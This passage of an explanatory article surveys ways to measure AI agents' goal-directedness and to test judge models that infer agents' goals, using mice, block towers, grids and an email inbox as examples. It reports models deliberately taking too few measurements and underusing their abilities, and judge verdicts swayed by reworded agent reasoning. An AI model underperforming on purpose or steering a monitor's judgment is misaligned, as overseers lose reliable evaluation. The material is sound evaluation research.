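Mohammadi also calculated what share of each judge's flags would be right if 5 per cent of runs were faulty. The share would be only 9 per cent for the judge that read just the reply. For the judge that checked each step, it could be anywhere from 55 to 100 per cent, because even a judge with no false alarms in 100 runs could have a real false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 per cent.

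### How much better than chance a goal predicts actions

Researchers can also measure without a judge how well an agent's behaviour fits a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum-entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better than chance a goal predicts the agent's actions.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Reaching the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The measure compares the mouse's choices with those of an imaginary mouse that wants the cheese but makes mistakes. The imaginary mouse chooses each action with probability

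P(action) = e^(β × utility of the action) / sum of e^(β × utility) over all the actions.

The higher the number β is, the more often the imaginary mouse goes to the cheese. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random. "Maximum entropy" means that the mouse is as random as its rate of success allows, so the formula assumes nothing else about it.

Suppose the real mouse goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The value of β that predicts this best is 1.10, which gives the two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average logarithm of the probability that this model assigns to the mouse's choices is

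0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) = −0.47.

Chance gives each action a probability of 0.5, and log₂(0.5) is −1, so the gain is −0.47 − (−1) = 0.53 bits per choice. The gain would be 1 bit for a mouse that always went to the cheese and zero for one that moved at random. MacDermott and colleagues work through the case of a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, for which the gain is 0.28 bits.

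The gains add up over many choices. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 18 times out of 20, the total gain is 10.6 bits, so its sequence of choices is about 1,600 times as probable under the goal as under chance.

But beating chance is a low standard. In the ordinary inbox, the script does the same things as the goal-pursuing program, so it gets the same score. The measure shows that a goal predicts the actions, but not that the goal causes them.

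An agent that reliably avoids a goal scores as high as one that reliably pursues it. Suppose the script can only archive each email in the changed inbox or mark it as answered. It always archives, which never lowers the count, so it scores the full 1 bit per email. MacDermott and colleagues point out that researchers could fix this by making the score negative whenever an agent does worse than chance.

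One test of the measure used a simulated agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff. When the agent made 10 per cent of its moves at random, it scored 2.4 for the goal it was built to pursue. A neural network also searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, and the agent scored 26.1 for that goal. The goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour is therefore not always the one its makers gave it.

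To use the measure, researchers need a candidate goal or a set of possible goals to search. They must also decide which outcomes count. If they count the agent's own actions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, so it would be pointless to measure a language model against the text it writes. They also need to be able to run different agents in the same environment, which they can do with a test inbox but not with old transcripts alone.

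In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective, partly because there is no natural limit to how finely we can specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also point out that agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away, that mouse may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell.

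Researchers can reduce the problem of how finely to specify a goal by creating situations in which the possible goals lead to different actions. An agent that wants a low count and one that wants a tidy inbox would both archive emails in the ordinary inbox, but only the first would start marking emails as answered in the changed inbox. The problem of competing agents is harder to avoid. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, what one agent was trying to do often depended on what the others were doing.

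### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability by asking how far a model uses its abilities when it has a goal. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. The model measures blocks well enough to reach 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random picking out of the 2 cm it could have gained, so its score is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. The best possible tower might be taller than 17 cm, but lacking the skill to find it doesn't lower the model's score.

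There were four main tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Build those two towers, despite random errors and distracting text |
| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights |

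To find out what each model could do, the researchers also tested the separate skills, such as estimating the height of one block or thinking of all the ways to arrange several. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully.

Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. The shortfall was clearest in measuring. Each reading of a block's height was typically off by 10 per cent, and a model could reduce the error by averaging several readings. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor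 pair of towers anyway.

The score measured more than skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building an arrangement they were given, but no better than the other models when they had to plan the arrangement as well as build it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its results and discouragement made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

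These models are old now, so we can't learn much about current ones from their scores. To use the method, researchers must also know the goal in advance, because the score covers only the goal in the instructions. They need a task that divides into parts, and they must measure the model's ability at each part. If the model doesn't try hard at the separate parts either, researchers will underestimate its abilities and its score will be too high. A model that has learned in training to finish tasks quickly may take few measurements because of that competing aim, and researchers can't tell this from the score.

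The method is most useful for testing a judge when the agent fails. Suppose an agent builds a short tower because it is bad at measuring, and a judge concludes that it didn't want a tall one. The score would show that the agent was doing its best, so the judge was wrong.

### Changing the circumstances

The best way to tell a goal from a habit is to change the situation and see whether the agent adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

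In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, but slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, a mouse that wants cheese should start going left.

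An agent can adjust to a change only if it detects it. An email agent whose goal is a low count would still archive all 40 emails in the changed inbox, just like the script, if it never checked the count again. The researchers therefore have to make sure that each agent sees the result of its actions.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports several such experiments on an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to navigate a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no statistically significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the path, the agent fetched the key and reached the target every time. This is good evidence that it was heading for the target rather than repeating a fixed route.

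When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Another grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the agent picked up that key 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. A judge that read only those runs might conclude that the agent wanted the key. To see how the key affected the agent's behaviour, the judge would also need the runs with the door, or runs in the same grid without a key.

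The animation studies suggest similar checks for the judge itself, such as reversing the order of events. If an agent crosses a grid from a red corner to a blue one, the same moves played backwards lead to the red corner, so the judge's answer for the destination should change from blue to red. If the answer stays blue, the judge isn't using the order of the moves.

Many software records become impossible when reversed. For example, an agent can't archive an email before it arrives. Judges may react differently to an impossible record. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* left some moves out of its block puzzles, so the remaining moves could seem to break the rules. GPT-OSS once treated every possible goal as equally plausible for this reason, while GPT-5.4 found the right goal despite a similar conflict. It is therefore best to reverse only records that remain possible,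 such as routes across a grid.

Another check is to remove loaded verbs. "The agent sneaked past the filter" could become "The agent sent the request to an address that the filter didn't cover". The facts are the same, so the judge's verdict should be too. In the closest existing test, from *Gaming the Judge* (2026), rewording only an agent's stated reasoning changed judge models' verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, though not on what its goal was.

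Moving the target or blocking the path requires running the agent again, because editing the old record wouldn't show what the agent would have done. The table shows the expected result of each check and whether any of these studies has tried it on a judge.

| Check | What should happen | Tried on judge models? |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of events | The judge names a different destination | Not in these studies |
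| Remove loaded verbs | The verdict stays the same | Only by rewording the agent's reasoning, for verdicts on success |
| Move the target | The agent follows it, and the judge names the same target in its new place | Not in these studies, only on agents |
| Block the path | The agent finds another way, and the judge names the same goal | Not in these studies, only on agents |

The changed inbox is a version of the last check, because it blocks the easiest way to lower the count. In the invented results, the judge flagged 90 per cent of the goal-pursuing programs in both inboxes, but the share of scripts it flagged fell from 92 per cent in the ordinary inbox to 20 per cent in the changed one. Such a judge would be responding to whether the agent adapted. If it had flagged 90 per cent of the scripts in the changed inbox too, it would only be recognising agents that archive a lot of emails.
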